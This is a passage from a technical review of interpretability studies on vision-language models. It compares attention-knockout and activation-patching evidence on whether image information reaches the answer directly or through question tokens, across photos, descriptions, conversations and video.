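| Questions | 5,525 | 100 | Unlikely |

Model size is an unlikely explanation because Zhang and colleagues got the same pattern from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their more sensitive measure should also have made a direct route easier to find. The number of image tokens blocked is also an unlikely explanation, because blocking all of them includes blocking the object. Blocking fewer tokens could do more harm if the answer position can still attend to the bench but not the book, because the bench may then pull it towards a wrong answer.

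The width of the window explains little for the wood-or-metal questions. Zhang and colleagues found no direct route from the image to the answer position even with a 15-layer window, which covers 38% of their model, while the ten-layer bands that Neo and colleagues used cover 31% of theirs. But Zhang and colleagues did not block the answer position from the image in all layers at once, and blocking all layers produced the largest loss in Neo and colleagues' study.

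The task and the prompt are more plausible explanations. If the question offers "wood" and "metal", visual evidence can strengthen one of these words, and the model only has to select the stronger one at the answer position. "What is on the bench?" doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to get "book" from the image, plausibly at the position after "It is a".

One detail in Zhang and colleagues' results fits this explanation. The only group of questions with a slight direct effect is about where an object is, and these questions don't contain the answer. Questions about what two objects have in common don't contain the answer either and showed no direct effect, but an answer such as "color" is easy to guess.

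We could test this by adding answer options to the questions in the second experiment, as in "What is on the bench, a book or a cup?", and keeping everything else the same. If the options matter, the loss from blocking the object should shrink. Repeating the original questions without "It is a" would test the prompt separately. A model may also switch to one route when an experiment blocks the other, which a later section covers.

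### Locations stored in object words

More recent work by Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied attention sinks) supports the text-mediated route for spatial questions with fixed options. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, they used activation patching instead of knockout. They ran a model on a photo and on its mirror image with the same question, then copied hidden states from the mirrored run into the original run at a single layer. Their restoration score works like the mediation fraction in the previous section, but uses the probability of the correct answer instead of perplexity.

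Copying the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers, which faded with depth. Copying all the text tokens had more and more effect in later layers, but we learn little from this, because the text presumably includes the answer position, which must hold the answer by the end. Copying only the object words is more informative. It changed the answer only in a narrow band of middle layers. For the bedroom photo, this would mean that "door" and "bed" hold their objects' locations for a few layers, until that information has reached later positions.

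Kang and colleagues then isolated the part of a word's hidden state that represents location. They placed an object in each of the 16 cells of a 4-by-4 grid and recorded the hidden state of the object's word each time. They subtracted the average over all cells to remove what the states had in common, such as the word's meaning. They then averaged the remainder over many objects to get one vector per cell, which they call a spatial ID.

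They suggest that such vectors could arise if the vector for a patch is roughly the sum of a content part and a position part. When "door" attends mostly to the patch that shows the door, the attention head copies both parts into the word's state. The position part is the same for every object in that place, so it remains after averaging across those objects.

To test whether these vectors affect answers, Kang and colleagues added them to object words, using real photos and choosing the vectors most likely to reverse the answer. Across 11 models, this reversed the preference between the two options in a median of about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The high rate for random vectors suggests that the intervention itself disturbs the models, so only the difference between the two rates is evidence that these vectors affect answers.

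Steering shows that the location encoded in an object word can change the answer, but a model might not normally use it. When LLaVA-1.5-7B answered wrongly, the locations encoded in its object words were also more likely to be wrong, which is some evidence that the model does use them.

### Image tokens that still matter in late layers

The image stays important much longer for a different kind of spatial question. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed models three colored squares in a row. The prompt asked for a color it did not name, such as the color of the square to the left of the green one.

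In one experiment, they copied the state of the answer position between two runs of Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers. Suppose the first image shows red, green and blue squares and the correct answer is "red". In the second run the squares have other colors, and the answer is "black", the color of the third square. Copying the answer position's state from the second run into the first had three possible results:

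| Layer copied | Answer in the first run | What the copied state seems to hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | Red | Nothing that changes the answer |
| 20–22 | Blue | "The third square" |
| 23–27 | Black | The color itself |

The middle row shows that the answer position first receives a pointer to a square and only then its color. The first prompt never mentions blue and asks about a different square, so its question tokens are unlikely to store that color. The simplest explanation is that the answer position reads the color from the image tokens after layer 20. The question tokens might still hold the colors of all three squares, and patching can't exclude this. Blocking attention from the answer position to the image tokens in the last eight layers would directly test whether the color comes from the image.

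Another experiment points to late reading. Cui and colleagues swapped the information about left and right in the image tokens while keeping the colors in place. Doing this at any layer up to about 24 switched the answer to the square on the other side. Some later position must therefore still read the image tokens at that depth, though that position could be a question token.

Swapping the tokens of the squares alone did not reliably switch the answer. The swap worked only when it covered whole strips of the image, including the background above and below each square, so information about the order of the squares is spread across background tokens. This information mostly comes from the image encoder. When Cui and colleagues removed it from the input vectors, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the squares fell from 100% to 60%, where chance is 33%.

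A knockout that covers only an object's patches could therefore miss much of the information about its location. The information outside those patches may also help explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B could still name a spatial relation after Liu and colleagues replaced one object's patches, as described in the previous section.

Four of the five models that Cui and colleagues tested broadly behaved this way. The exception was Pixtral-12B, where swapping the strips had an effect only in layers 8 to 17. This model seems to compute the order inside the language model instead of taking it from the image encoder. It doesn't do this very well, since it answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly.

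These results seem to conflict with those of Kang and colleagues, who found that image tokens lose their influence after the middle layers. The difference may come from the questions. Those used by Kang and colleagues offered "left" and "right" as answers, while the questions about the squares required a color that was not in the prompt. The studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Neo and colleagues differ in the same way. The models differ too, so the pattern is only suggestive.

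### A summary in the last image tokens

Another possibility is that a few tokens collect the image information first, and the text tokens then get it only from those. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) proposed this for LLaVA in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, after studying factual questions such as "Name a movie directed by this director". They measured how much each image token contributed to the phrase referring to the image ("this director"). Like the sink studies, they measured the weighted vector instead of the attention weight alone, but this measurement is still not an intervention.

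The contributions were largest in the first layer and came mainly from the last image tokens (540 to 576). Basu and colleagues suggested that these tokens may summarize the information relevant to the question, but left this for others to test. The causal mask rules out part of this idea, because any summary in the image tokens must be the same for every question.

Neo and colleagues tested whether the last row of image tokens gathers a summary of the image by blocking that row from attending to the rest of the image. Performance stayed at 1.00 whether they blocked one band of layers at a time or all layers at once. The block also had little effect on LLaVA-Phi-3.

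This is good evidence that LLaVA doesn't build such a summary inside the language model, at least for naming objects. But the image encoder could already have put a summary in the image tokens, and blocking attention in the language model wouldn't remove it. In the first layer, image tokens have not yet attended to one another in the language model, so anything the text gets from them comes from the encoder. The last row also has only 24 tokens, while Basu and colleagues pointed to 37. Blocking attention from the text to those 37 would test their idea more directly.

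Their other main result on information transfer fits the knockout results more easily. The phrase that refers to the image contributed most to the question's last token in layers 16 and 17, near the middle of the model. This agrees with the middle-layer step from question to answer position that Zhang and colleagues found, and with the text-mediated path in the safety-verdict study.

### Models with a single gate

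In some models, one token acts as a summary of the image. Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, studied Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained on images and text together from the start and can generate both. They compared these with models built on an existing language model, such as LLaVA-OneVision. In each model, they blocked all text tokens from attending to either the special token that marks the end of the image or the image tokens.

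| Model | Task | Intact | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, blocking attention to one token did more harm than blocking attention to the whole image. Serra and colleagues say the same of Emu3, but their figures show that blocking the whole image did more harm for questions, so the token is a less complete gate for image information in that model. Because "text" covers both the question and the answer position, the results don't show which of the two gets image information from the token.

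LLaVA-OneVision's score of zero is suspicious, because many of these questions have yes-or-no answers and even a model without an image should get some right. The block probably disrupted the model's output as well as removing the image. The unchanged score of 0.80 is more informative, because it shows that this model doesn't need the end-of-image token.

Activation patching confirmed the role of the gate. Serra and colleagues copied the state of the end-of-image token from a run on a photo of one animal into a run on a photo of another. This changed which of the two animals the model preferred in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, but had no effect in LLaVA-OneVision. Attention weights alone would have been misleading, because the last image token received 66% to 86% of the text's attention to the image in the middle and late layers of Chameleon-7B, yet blocking it did far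 less damage than blocking the gate.

The ability to generate images is not enough to produce a gate, since Janus and VILA-U can also generate images but showed none. Those two models build on existing language models, whereas Chameleon and Emu3 were trained on images and text from the start. But Chameleon and Emu3 also share a type of image encoder that captures local detail rather than whole objects, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the encoder from that of the training.

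Further training can remove the gate. When Serra and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 15,000 examples with the end-of-image token blocked, the models learned to pass visual information through other tokens, and blocking the end-of-image token afterwards did little harm. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did not remove the models' dependence on that token.

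## Descriptions, dialogue and video

A model needs only one step to produce an answer such as "right" or "wood". A description of the bedroom photo may take a hundred steps, and at each one the newest token can attend again to the image and also to everything the model has already written. If the reply already contains "a bed with a door on its right", the model can take the door's position from those words when it writes a later sentence.

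The hidden states of the image and the question stay the same while the model generates its reply, because they cannot attend to the reply. The model computes their keys and values once and stores them, so experimenters can choose when to block a path as well as where.

### Describing a photo

Kaduri and colleagues ran their knockouts on InternVL2-76B, which they prompted to "describe the image" for 80 photos of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. GPT-4 matched objects to produce the F1 scores below, and even a nearly unchanged description scores only about 0.8.

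| Tokens blocked from the image | Layers blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | All | 0.4 |
| Question tokens | All | 0 |
| Generated tokens, question tokens or both | All except 20–40 | 0.75–0.81 |

In the first row, visual information could reach the reply only through the prompt's text tokens. The model still described a black cat in a white sink, but left out the faucet, the mouthwash and the toothpaste. For a photo of a marine in a white cap, it described the cap as black. The instruction tokens evidently hold a rough summary of the scene, even though "describe the image" doesn't mention anything in it.

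The missing details seem to come directly from the image. Kaduri and colleagues collected 231 objects that disappeared from the descriptions under this block and checked where the model attended when it named them in its normal descriptions. In the middle layers, attention peaked within one token's width of the object in almost 73% of cases. This is only a correlation, but the knockout had already shown that naming these objects depends on direct access to the image.

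The last row shows that InternVL2 can describe a photo when text tokens can attend to the image in only a quarter of the layers. Blocking this attention in layers 0 to 19 hardly worsened the descriptions, so the model doesn't need an early transfer of information from image to text. This result is also relevant to the dispute about early layers in LLaVA. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, most of the transfer happened in layers 4 to 20, about half of that model.

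### An apology instead of a description

The score of 0 in the second row is harder to interpret. With the question tokens blocked, InternVL2 apologized instead of describing the image. In one reply it said "I don't have access to visual content", and in another it repeated "I'm sorry" dozens of times. A refusal names no objects, so its F1 is 0 however much visual information the model still has.

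The way a reply begins may explain part of this. Kaduri and colleagues count all the text in the prompt as question tokens, and the last of these positions produces the first word of the reply. The block keeps image information from reaching that position. Once the model has written "I'm sorry", the most likely continuation is a refusal, even though the generated tokens can attend to the whole image.

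Under the same block, LLaVA-1.5-7B invented scenes instead of refusing. It described the photo of pigeons around a bagel as a person with a tie in front of a shop. Its generated tokens could attend to the image tokens at every step, so this failure is better evidence that the model needs image information in the question tokens. The loss was not always complete. LLaVA described the cat in the sink as a black and white cat on a table, which scored 0.28.

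So the 0 probably overstates how much content InternVL2 lost, although some of the loss is likely real. We could separate the two effects by starting the reply with "The image shows a" and letting the model continue. If it then described the right scene, the block would mainly have caused a refusal.

### Keeping a twentieth of the image

Kaduri and colleagues also tested how much of the image a reply needs. In each layer, they kept the text tokens and only the image tokens that received the most attention, and called this the compressed context. The quality of the descriptions had already leveled off with 5% of the image tokens.

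They then used the compressed context from "describe the image" to answer new questions without processing the photo again. The questions came from ten perception tasks in MME, a benchmark with yes-or-no answers, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

| What the model could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole image, processed again for each question | 84.8% |
| Text tokens and 5% of image tokens | 81.5% |
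| Text tokens and 2% of image tokens | 77.2% |
| 2% of image tokens alone | 62.4% |
| Text tokens alone | 61.0% |
| GPT-4 with the model's written description | 73.2% |

With the text tokens alone, accuracy was 73.5% on questions about the type of scene and 72.5% on artworks, but only 46.7% on both counting and color. This fits the idea that the text tokens hold a rough summary of the image. Accuracy was 11 points above chance with the text tokens alone, 12 with 2% of the image tokens alone, and 27 with both, so their contributions roughly add up.

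The paper's introduction describes the compressed context as 20 times smaller, but its results table lists 201 tokens against 1,695, which is about 8 times smaller.

### Blocking one word of a reply

Blocking attention to the image at chosen words, rather than for a whole reply, can show which words depend on it. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) did this in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*. They showed models a photo of a fruit with an unrelated math puzzle, and asked them to name the fruit in one sentence and solve the puzzle in the next.

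They blocked the image in two ways. In "lazy" blocking, only the position producing the next token cannot attend to the image. In "total" blocking, no token after the image can attend to it while the model computes the next token. The table gives the percentage of fruits named correctly.

| Model | No block | Lazy, at the name | Total, at the name | Total, in the words before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
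| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 65.1 | 6.4 | 31.1 | 69.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.9 | 33.4 | 15.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.8 | 36.1 | 37.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.3 | 46.7 | 28.5 | 69.5 |

The models need the image when they name the fruit, but not while they write "The fruit in the image is". The small gains in the last column probably don't mean much. Blocking the first token of the prompt, which should carry no information about the fruit, also raised the larger LLaVA model's accuracy to 71.1%, so something else may have lowered the unblocked score.

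In both 7-billion-parameter models, total blocking did more harm than lazy blocking, so other tokens must have passed on some visual information. In Qwen, these could only have been the template tokens after the image and the first words of the reply, because its prompt puts the instruction before the image.

What the models wrote under total blocking varied:

- The smallest LLaVA model often took a noun from the puzzle, as in "The fruit in the image is chairs".
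- LLaVA-OneVision-7B fell back on common fruits. It answered "banana" for 579 of the 938 photos, although only 73 showed bananas.
- Qwen2.5-VL-7B denied that there was a relevant image in about 44% of its replies. Some of these denials continued after the model could read the image again.
- The Qwen models sometimes recovered, as in "not oranges; it is a close-up of oranges".

The model can recover because the block lasts for only one step. If it writes "not" during that step, it can read the image again for the next word. The block's short duration may also explain some of the correct answers. Gupta and colleagues start the block after the word "is", so a model that continues with "a" can read the image again before it writes "strawberry". The smallest LLaVA model answered "strawberry" for 69 of the 180 strawberry photos and for none of the other photos, which it could not have done without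 any visual information.

When LLaVA-OneVision-7B could not attend to its own earlier output, it named a fruit in 26% of replies instead of 94%, and often repeated "the fruit in the fruit in the fruit". This shows that the model needs its earlier words to form a sentence, but not that those words carry visual information. Blocking the instruction at the end of the first sentence reduced the share of replies with an answer to the puzzle from 84% to 0.2%, because the model stopped after naming the fruit.

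### Reasoning before the answer

Osaka and colleagues varied the layer and the answer token at which blocking started. Most of their experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-32B. When the model answered counting questions directly, it didn't need the image after processing the question. They then asked it to inspect the image and reason step by step in at most 120 words before answering.

When the model reasoned, it did need the image during the reply. On 50 synthetic scenes, blocking the image from the start lowered accuracy by 24 or 28 percentage points, depending on the run's technical settings. Blocking it after 32 tokens still caused about two thirds of the loss from blocking it after the first token, and blocking it after 64 caused little. On real photos from TallyQA, a collection of counting questions, blocking the image after 32 tokens caused no loss. Reasoning made the model depend on the image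 during the reply for those photos too, but didn't make it more accurate.

Text can replace the image if it contains the facts the reply needs. When the prompt listed every object with its color, blocking attention to the image during the reply did no harm. It still did harm when the list left out the colors or when the prompt had unrelated text of the same length instead.

The same should apply to facts that the model itself writes. To test this, Osaka and colleagues used conversations in which the first question asked which quarter of the image contains, say, the only red triangle, and the second asked how many blue objects are in that quarter. Accuracy fell by 16.7 points when they blocked the image just before the model wrote the first color it needed. It did not fall when they blocked the image once the text contained enough information to give the count.

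They also replaced the image's stored keys and values with those from a recolored version that had a different count. This moved the model's answers toward the new count if done before the model had written the colors, but not afterwards. General disruption would not push answers toward a particular number, so the earlier loss does seem to reflect missing visual content. It is less certain that writing the colors down causes the difference, because the model may also have settled on an answer by then.

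The model's reply depends on more than the visible text. In another test, the model had to continue a reply from its first 64 tokens. Osaka and colleagues varied whether the second question's tokens could attend to the image, both when the model first wrote those 64 tokens and when it processed them again.

| Question could read the image when the model first wrote the tokens | Question could read the image in the rerun | Accuracy with image open | Accuracy with image blocked from token 65 |
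|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87% | 81% |
| Yes | No | 80% | 66% |
| No | Yes | 83% | 67% |
| No | No | 69% | 33% |

The first two rows have identical text, but the loss grows from 6 to 14 points when the question tokens can't attend to the image tokens. Hidden states for the same words can therefore hold different amounts of visual information. The 33% in the last row is what a model would get by always giving the same answer.

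InternVL3-14B showed the same contrast between direct answers and reasoning. Blocking the question had a briefer effect, which appeared only when the image was blocked from the start of the reply.

### Later turns of a conversation

In a longer conversation, the user may ask about something that no earlier reply mentioned. In *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,064 conversations from VisDial, each with ten questions about a photo. They made the stored image unreadable after the first turn and measured how well the model predicted the reference answers.

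The average loss rose by 0.32 nats, so the probability of a typical answer token fell by about 28%. In the quarter of conversations that depended most on the image, the loss rose by 0.97 nats, but in another quarter the model did better without the image. VisDial supplies a caption throughout the conversation, so some questions may need little else. For a second model, Idefics3-8B, removing the image lowered the average loss.

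Chen and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to test which facts the text retains, using 80 images and two facts about each. They wrote a first reply that mentioned only one of the facts, then blocked the image and asked about either one. Mentioning a fact greatly increased the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one. Having read the image earlier did not reliably help the model answer about the fact left out of the reply. This agrees with the MME results, where the text tokens alone were useless for counts and colors.

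Another of their results seems to conflict with the compressed context. In 200 conversations, they divided each image into 16 regions and kept those that received the most attention during the first question. Keeping these regions worked worse for later questions than keeping random ones. In 152 conversations, the most-attended region was the first one in the sequence, and removing such regions improved later predictions.

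The difference may come from how each study chose the tokens. Kaduri and colleagues selected them separately in each layer, under a general instruction to describe everything, and also kept the text tokens. Chen and colleagues used a specific question to select whole regions, and attention to the door during one question is a poor predictor of whether the user will ask about the curtains next.

### Choosing a description of a video

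Testa and colleagues tested multi-token replies on video, using the pairs of Italian descriptions introduced earlier and 16 frames per video. They inserted each description as the model's reply and scored every word in it, rather than letting the model generate its own.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct sentence scored higher. In the blocked runs, either the user's text, which includes both descriptions, or the reply could not attend to the video. The figures for these runs come from subtracting the published changes from rounded scores.

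| Model and type of detail | Full access | User text blocked | Reply blocked | No video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, spatial | 67 | 55 | 67 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, causal | 81 | 66 | 81 | 62 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, spatial | 68 | 57 | 67 | 55 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, causal | 81 | 68 | 81 | 66 |

When the user's text couldn't attend to the frames, the models did little better than without a video, even though every word of the reply still could. Blocking the reply's attention to the frames had little effect. For this task, nearly all the useful visual information goes through the two descriptions in the prompt. This is compatible with the results on free descriptions, because here the prompt already contains every detail the reply needs.

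Within the two descriptions, nouns depended most on the video overall, but verbs mattered more in questions about the order of events. In LLaVA, the largest effects often came from the words that differed between the descriptions.

The results for the order of events are less informative because both models scored below chance even with the video. The bias toward certain time words, described earlier, was especially clear in the 523 pairs where the correct sentence used "while". On those pairs, Qwen was right 13% of the time with the video and 12% without it, so knocking out the video could change little.

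### Attention between frames

In video, tokens in later frames can attend to earlier frames, a path that doesn't exist in a single photo. *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (2025) treats this path separately from attention within a frame and attention from the text to the video.

*Map the Flow* blocked attention between frames in a version of LLaVA-NeXT-7B fine-tuned on video, using only questions the model had previously answered correctly. Blocking this attention in the first half of the layers reduced accuracy by 18 to 61 percentage points. In one open-ended reply, the model's description changed from a person standing up to a person sitting down on a chair. The question tokens could still attend to every frame, but that was often not enough for the model to work out the order of events.

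The smaller drops are more serious than they look. Three tasks have two options, so guessing would lower accuracy by only 50 points.

| Task | Options | Drop in points | Share of the way down to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action or its reverse | 2 | 24.1 | 48% |
| Which action came first | 2 | 20.2 | 40% |
| Order of two scenes | 2 | 18.0 | 36% |
| Direction of movement | 4 | 44.8 | 60% |
| Number of moving objects | 4 | 60.8 | 81% |

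The same block, applied in sliding windows, had little effect on most tasks in the version of the model trained only on images, so the model seems to have learned to compare frames in this way from training on video. After this comparison, information follows a route similar to the one for photos, moving from the video to the question tokens in early to middle layers and then to the answer position in middle to late layers.

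*Causality Matters* (2025) reports a similar order. Blocking attention between frames had the largest effect near layer 10, but it lowered the answer's probability by only 4% to 6%. *Map the Flow* blocked half the model at once, which leaves information far fewer other routes, so the sizes of the two effects aren't comparable.

### What single-token experiments miss

Many knockout studies measure only the first token of the answer. *CircuitProbe* (2025), another study of video models, does this when it blocks attention from the answer position to different parts of the video. Measuring only the first token works if that token is the answer, but a description usually begins with "The", which the model can predict without visual information.

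Even when the first token is the answer, the result may not apply to a longer reply. Osaka and colleagues kept the instruction to reason step by step but started the reply with "Answer:", so the model had to answer at once. Blocking the image during the reply then did not lower accuracy. It did lower accuracy, with the same images and instruction, when the model could write out its reasoning. An experiment on the short reply alone would have suggested that the model no longer needed the image once it had processed the question.

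Measuring at a fixed later token doesn't solve the problem, because replies state the relevant facts at different points. In the conversations about colored objects, some replies already contained the needed colors at token 64, and all 42 correct answers among them stayed correct when Osaka and colleagues blocked attention to the image from there on. Other replies had not yet mentioned any useful color. Among these, the same block reduced the number of correct answers from 62 to 29 when the question tokens had also been prevented from attending to the image.

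## When blocked information takes another route

Suppose the answer position in the bedroom example can learn where the door is from either the image tokens or the question tokens, and that either source is enough to produce "right". Blocking the two routes separately and then together gives these results:

| Route blocked | What the answer position can still use | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Image tokens and question tokens | "right" |
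| Direct | Question tokens | "right" |
| Text-mediated | Image tokens | "right" |
| Both | Neither | A guess |

The last row shows that the model needs at least one of the two routes, even though blocking either one alone suggests that it doesn't matter. The table doesn't show which route the intact model uses. It might rely on the image tokens and use the question tokens only when that route is blocked, do the reverse, or always combine the two.

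### Necessary, sufficient or used

A knockout tests only whether a path is necessary, meaning that the model can't produce the answer without it. A path is sufficient if the model can produce the answer when no other path carries the relevant information. It is used if, in an undisturbed run, the information that decides the answer arrives through it. In the example, both routes are sufficient and neither is necessary, but we don't know which of them the model uses.

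Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare such cases to logic gates in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs, so removing one changes nothing, and an experimenter who only removes inputs will miss them. Restoring either one in a broken run would repair the output. An AND gate needs both inputs, so removing either one breaks the output, but restoring only one repairs nothing, and an experimenter who only restores inputs will miss them.

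If blocking one route into an OR gate has no effect, the route may still be in use or may only be a backup. Mueller (2024) illustrates the two possibilities in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once, both break the bottle, although neither was needed. This is called overdetermination. If Suzy's rock hits first, it breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it only if hers hadn't. This is called preemption. In both cases, the bottle would still break without Suzy's rock. In a network, the model uses both routes under overdetermination, while under preemption it uses one and the other is a backup.

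Mueller adds that strict overdetermination had not been demonstrated in large language models at the time. The effects of parallel components usually add up, so removing one component lowers the answer's score at least a little. That drop can easily be too small to change accuracy.

### How activation patching tests use

Activation patching leaves every attention edge open and changes the hidden states at some positions, so the mirror-image test from an earlier section can show which tokens the model uses. We run the model on the bedroom photo, replace the question tokens' states with those from a run on the mirrored photo, and measure how far the answer moves from "right" toward "left".

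The question is the same in both runs, so any difference between the two sets of question states must come from the photo. If copying the question states changes the answer to "left", later positions must be getting the door's location from the question tokens. Copying the image token states instead tests whether later positions still get the location from the image tokens.

The restoration score expresses the result as a share of the difference between the two runs:

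restoration score = (P_patched − P_original) / (P_mirrored − P_original)

Each P is the probability of "left". If P is 0.05 for the original photo, 0.85 for the mirrored one and 0.45 after patching, the score is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5, so the patch transferred half the difference.

Patching can detect only what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads, paired with one about the country Joe Biden leads. Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two people, but not those that make the answer a country, because the answer to both prompts is a country. Similarly, patching between the bedroom photo and its mirror image can show how the model identifies which side the door is on, but not how it detects that there is a door.

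### Different routes for different tasks

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* applies patching and knockout to the same models and tasks. Its main model is Qwen3-VL-4B, and it covers three kinds of question:

- recognition, such as "What is the shape of the object in the image?"
- spatial relations, such as "Where is the cup in relation to the plate?"
- localization, such as "Where is the cup in the image?"

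Each task has 400 synthetic images of colored shapes on a white background, along with a set of natural images. For recognition, the natural images and questions come from Neo and colleagues.

In the main patching test, the question tokens hold states from a second image in every layer, while the image tokens still represent the first. The answer then shows which tokens' information the model used. It matched the second image in 98% of synthetic and 91.4% of natural cases for spatial relations, but matched the first image in 100% of synthetic and 96.7% of natural cases for recognition.

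When patching was done one layer at a time on spatial relations, the image tokens lost their influence on the answer in the middle layers as the question tokens gained it. For recognition, patching the image tokens still changed the answer in later layers, and patching the question tokens had no effect in any layer. This indicates that information about spatial relations reaches the answer through the question tokens, while information for recognition comes directly from the image tokens.

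The route for localization depended on the images. With a single shape on a white background, the answer always followed the image tokens. With photographs, it followed the question tokens in 89.9% of cases. *Pathways* suggests that in a photograph the model must first pick out the right object from several, which may require the question tokens. This is plausible but untested, because the two sets of images also differ in many other ways.

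When the recognition prompt listed the possible answers ("Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle"), patching the question tokens in the middle layers began to change the answer. This fits the earlier evidence from LLaVA that visual information gathers at option words such as "wood". Merely rewording a question did not change the dominant route in any task.

The pattern was similar in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, and in InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, although the last two had lower restoration scores. One exception was that LLaVA used the question tokens for localization even with synthetic images.

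### Knockouts on the same tasks

If recognition uses the direct route, we might expect a block on that route to ruin it. *Pathways* blocked each path in all layers of Qwen3-VL-4B, with these changes in accuracy:

| Task | Answers that follow the question tokens under patching | Intact accuracy | Image to answer position blocked | Image to question blocked | Question to answer position blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
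| Recognition, synthetic | 0% | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, natural | 3.3% | 97.9% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations, synthetic | 98.0% | 100% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Relations, natural | 91.4% | 85.1% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localization, synthetic | 0% | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localization, natural | 89.9% | 55.7% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Blocking the direct route barely reduced performance in any task. For recognition, a reader with only the knockout results would probably have concluded that the answer position does not take information directly from the image, but patching suggests that it does.

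Blocking the path from image to question reduced accuracy more, mainly in the tasks where patching had found the text-mediated route. Blocking and patching give the same order of tasks here. Qwen still kept roughly 40% of the accuracy that the image adds on natural relations, and 86% on synthetic ones.

*Pathways* describes the text-mediated route as a fallback for the direct one. Based on these figures, the direct route also seems able to substitute for the text-mediated one. Qwen normally answers questions about relations using image information that passes through the question tokens, but it can still answer many of these questions when those tokens never attend to the image.

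### Question tokens without an image

To test whether the question tokens are sufficient, *Pathways* replaced the image with random noise and copied in the question states from a run with the real image. The answer position kept its own states, so it could get the real image's content only from the copied question states.

On natural images, accuracy was 94.9% for relations, 95.8% for localization and 81.9% for recognition, counting only questions the intact model had answered correctly. On synthetic images it was 100% for all three. Recognition on natural images rose to 91.7% with a plain black or white image instead of noise, so the noise itself may disturb the model slightly.

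The recognition result is the striking one because the same question tokens had almost no influence when the image tokens showed something else. The question tokens evidently hold the object's identity, or at least enough information to choose it from the allowed answers. Because the copied states come from an undisturbed run, the question tokens must hold this information even when nothing is blocked. The first half of the text-mediated route therefore operates normally during recognition, and only the second half seems to be unused.

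### What the special tokens carry

These experiments never patched or blocked the special tokens, so visual information may also have reached the answer position through them.

Template tokens carry information about the question to the answer position. When Qwen's answer position could not attend to the question in any layer, the model still answered 83.6% of the natural relations questions correctly. To do so, it needed information about which two objects the question concerned. The image tokens can't have supplied this, because they come before the question and can't attend to it, which leaves the template tokens after the question. These may well pass on the answer too, along with any visual information the question tokens had gathered.

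This weakens the evidence for a direct route. During recognition, some of the information that appears to come straight from the image may have passed through a template token. The layer-by-layer patching limits this problem, because image tokens that still change the answer in later layers can't have passed on everything earlier. But a template token could also read from them in those later layers. Patching and blocking the special tokens as a separate group would settle this.

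### An exception in LLaVA

LLaVA-1.5-7B's results on synthetic recognition are hard to reconcile with a purely direct route. Its accuracy was 100%, and patching showed no text mediation. Yet blocking the path from image to question lowered accuracy by 75.5 points to 24.5%, the same as without an image. Blocking the direct route lowered it by only 0.5 points.

An AND gate might explain this. The question tokens may need general information from the image, such as the fact that it shows one colored shape, before the answer position can find the right patches. This information is the same for a circle and a star, so patching between the two images would not reveal it, but the knockout would remove it and cause the answer to fail. Alternatively, the block may simply disturb LLaVA more than Qwen. We could test the first explanation by copying in question states from a run on an image of a different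 shape while the image-to-question path is blocked. If the general information is all the question tokens contribute, accuracy should recover.

Qwen had only 61 natural recognition pairs, but the answer followed the image in 59 of them (95% confidence interval about 89% to 99%), so the small number is less of a problem than it may seem. In the larger Qwen models, the answer followed the image in all 73 and all 56 pairs. The sample is narrow, however, because most of the questions ask what a person is holding, and *Pathways* kept only pairs in which the model had answered both questions correctly. The loss of 2.7 points from blocking image to question amounts to four of 146 questions.

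### The disagreement between the early LLaVA studies

Zhang and colleagues found a text-mediated route, while Neo and colleagues found signs of a direct one. The patching results in *Pathways* support the idea that these findings conflict because the two studies' questions differed, so each study may be right about its own questions.

Rerouting is another reason to distrust Zhang and colleagues' finding that blocking the direct route had almost no effect. *Pathways* shows that this can happen even when a model uses that route, so the finding doesn't rule out direct reading. But because rerouting can only hide an effect, it can't explain why blocking the question lowered the probability of the answer in their study, or why blocking the object's patches made the model fail in the other study. Those losses reflect either missing information or damage from the block.

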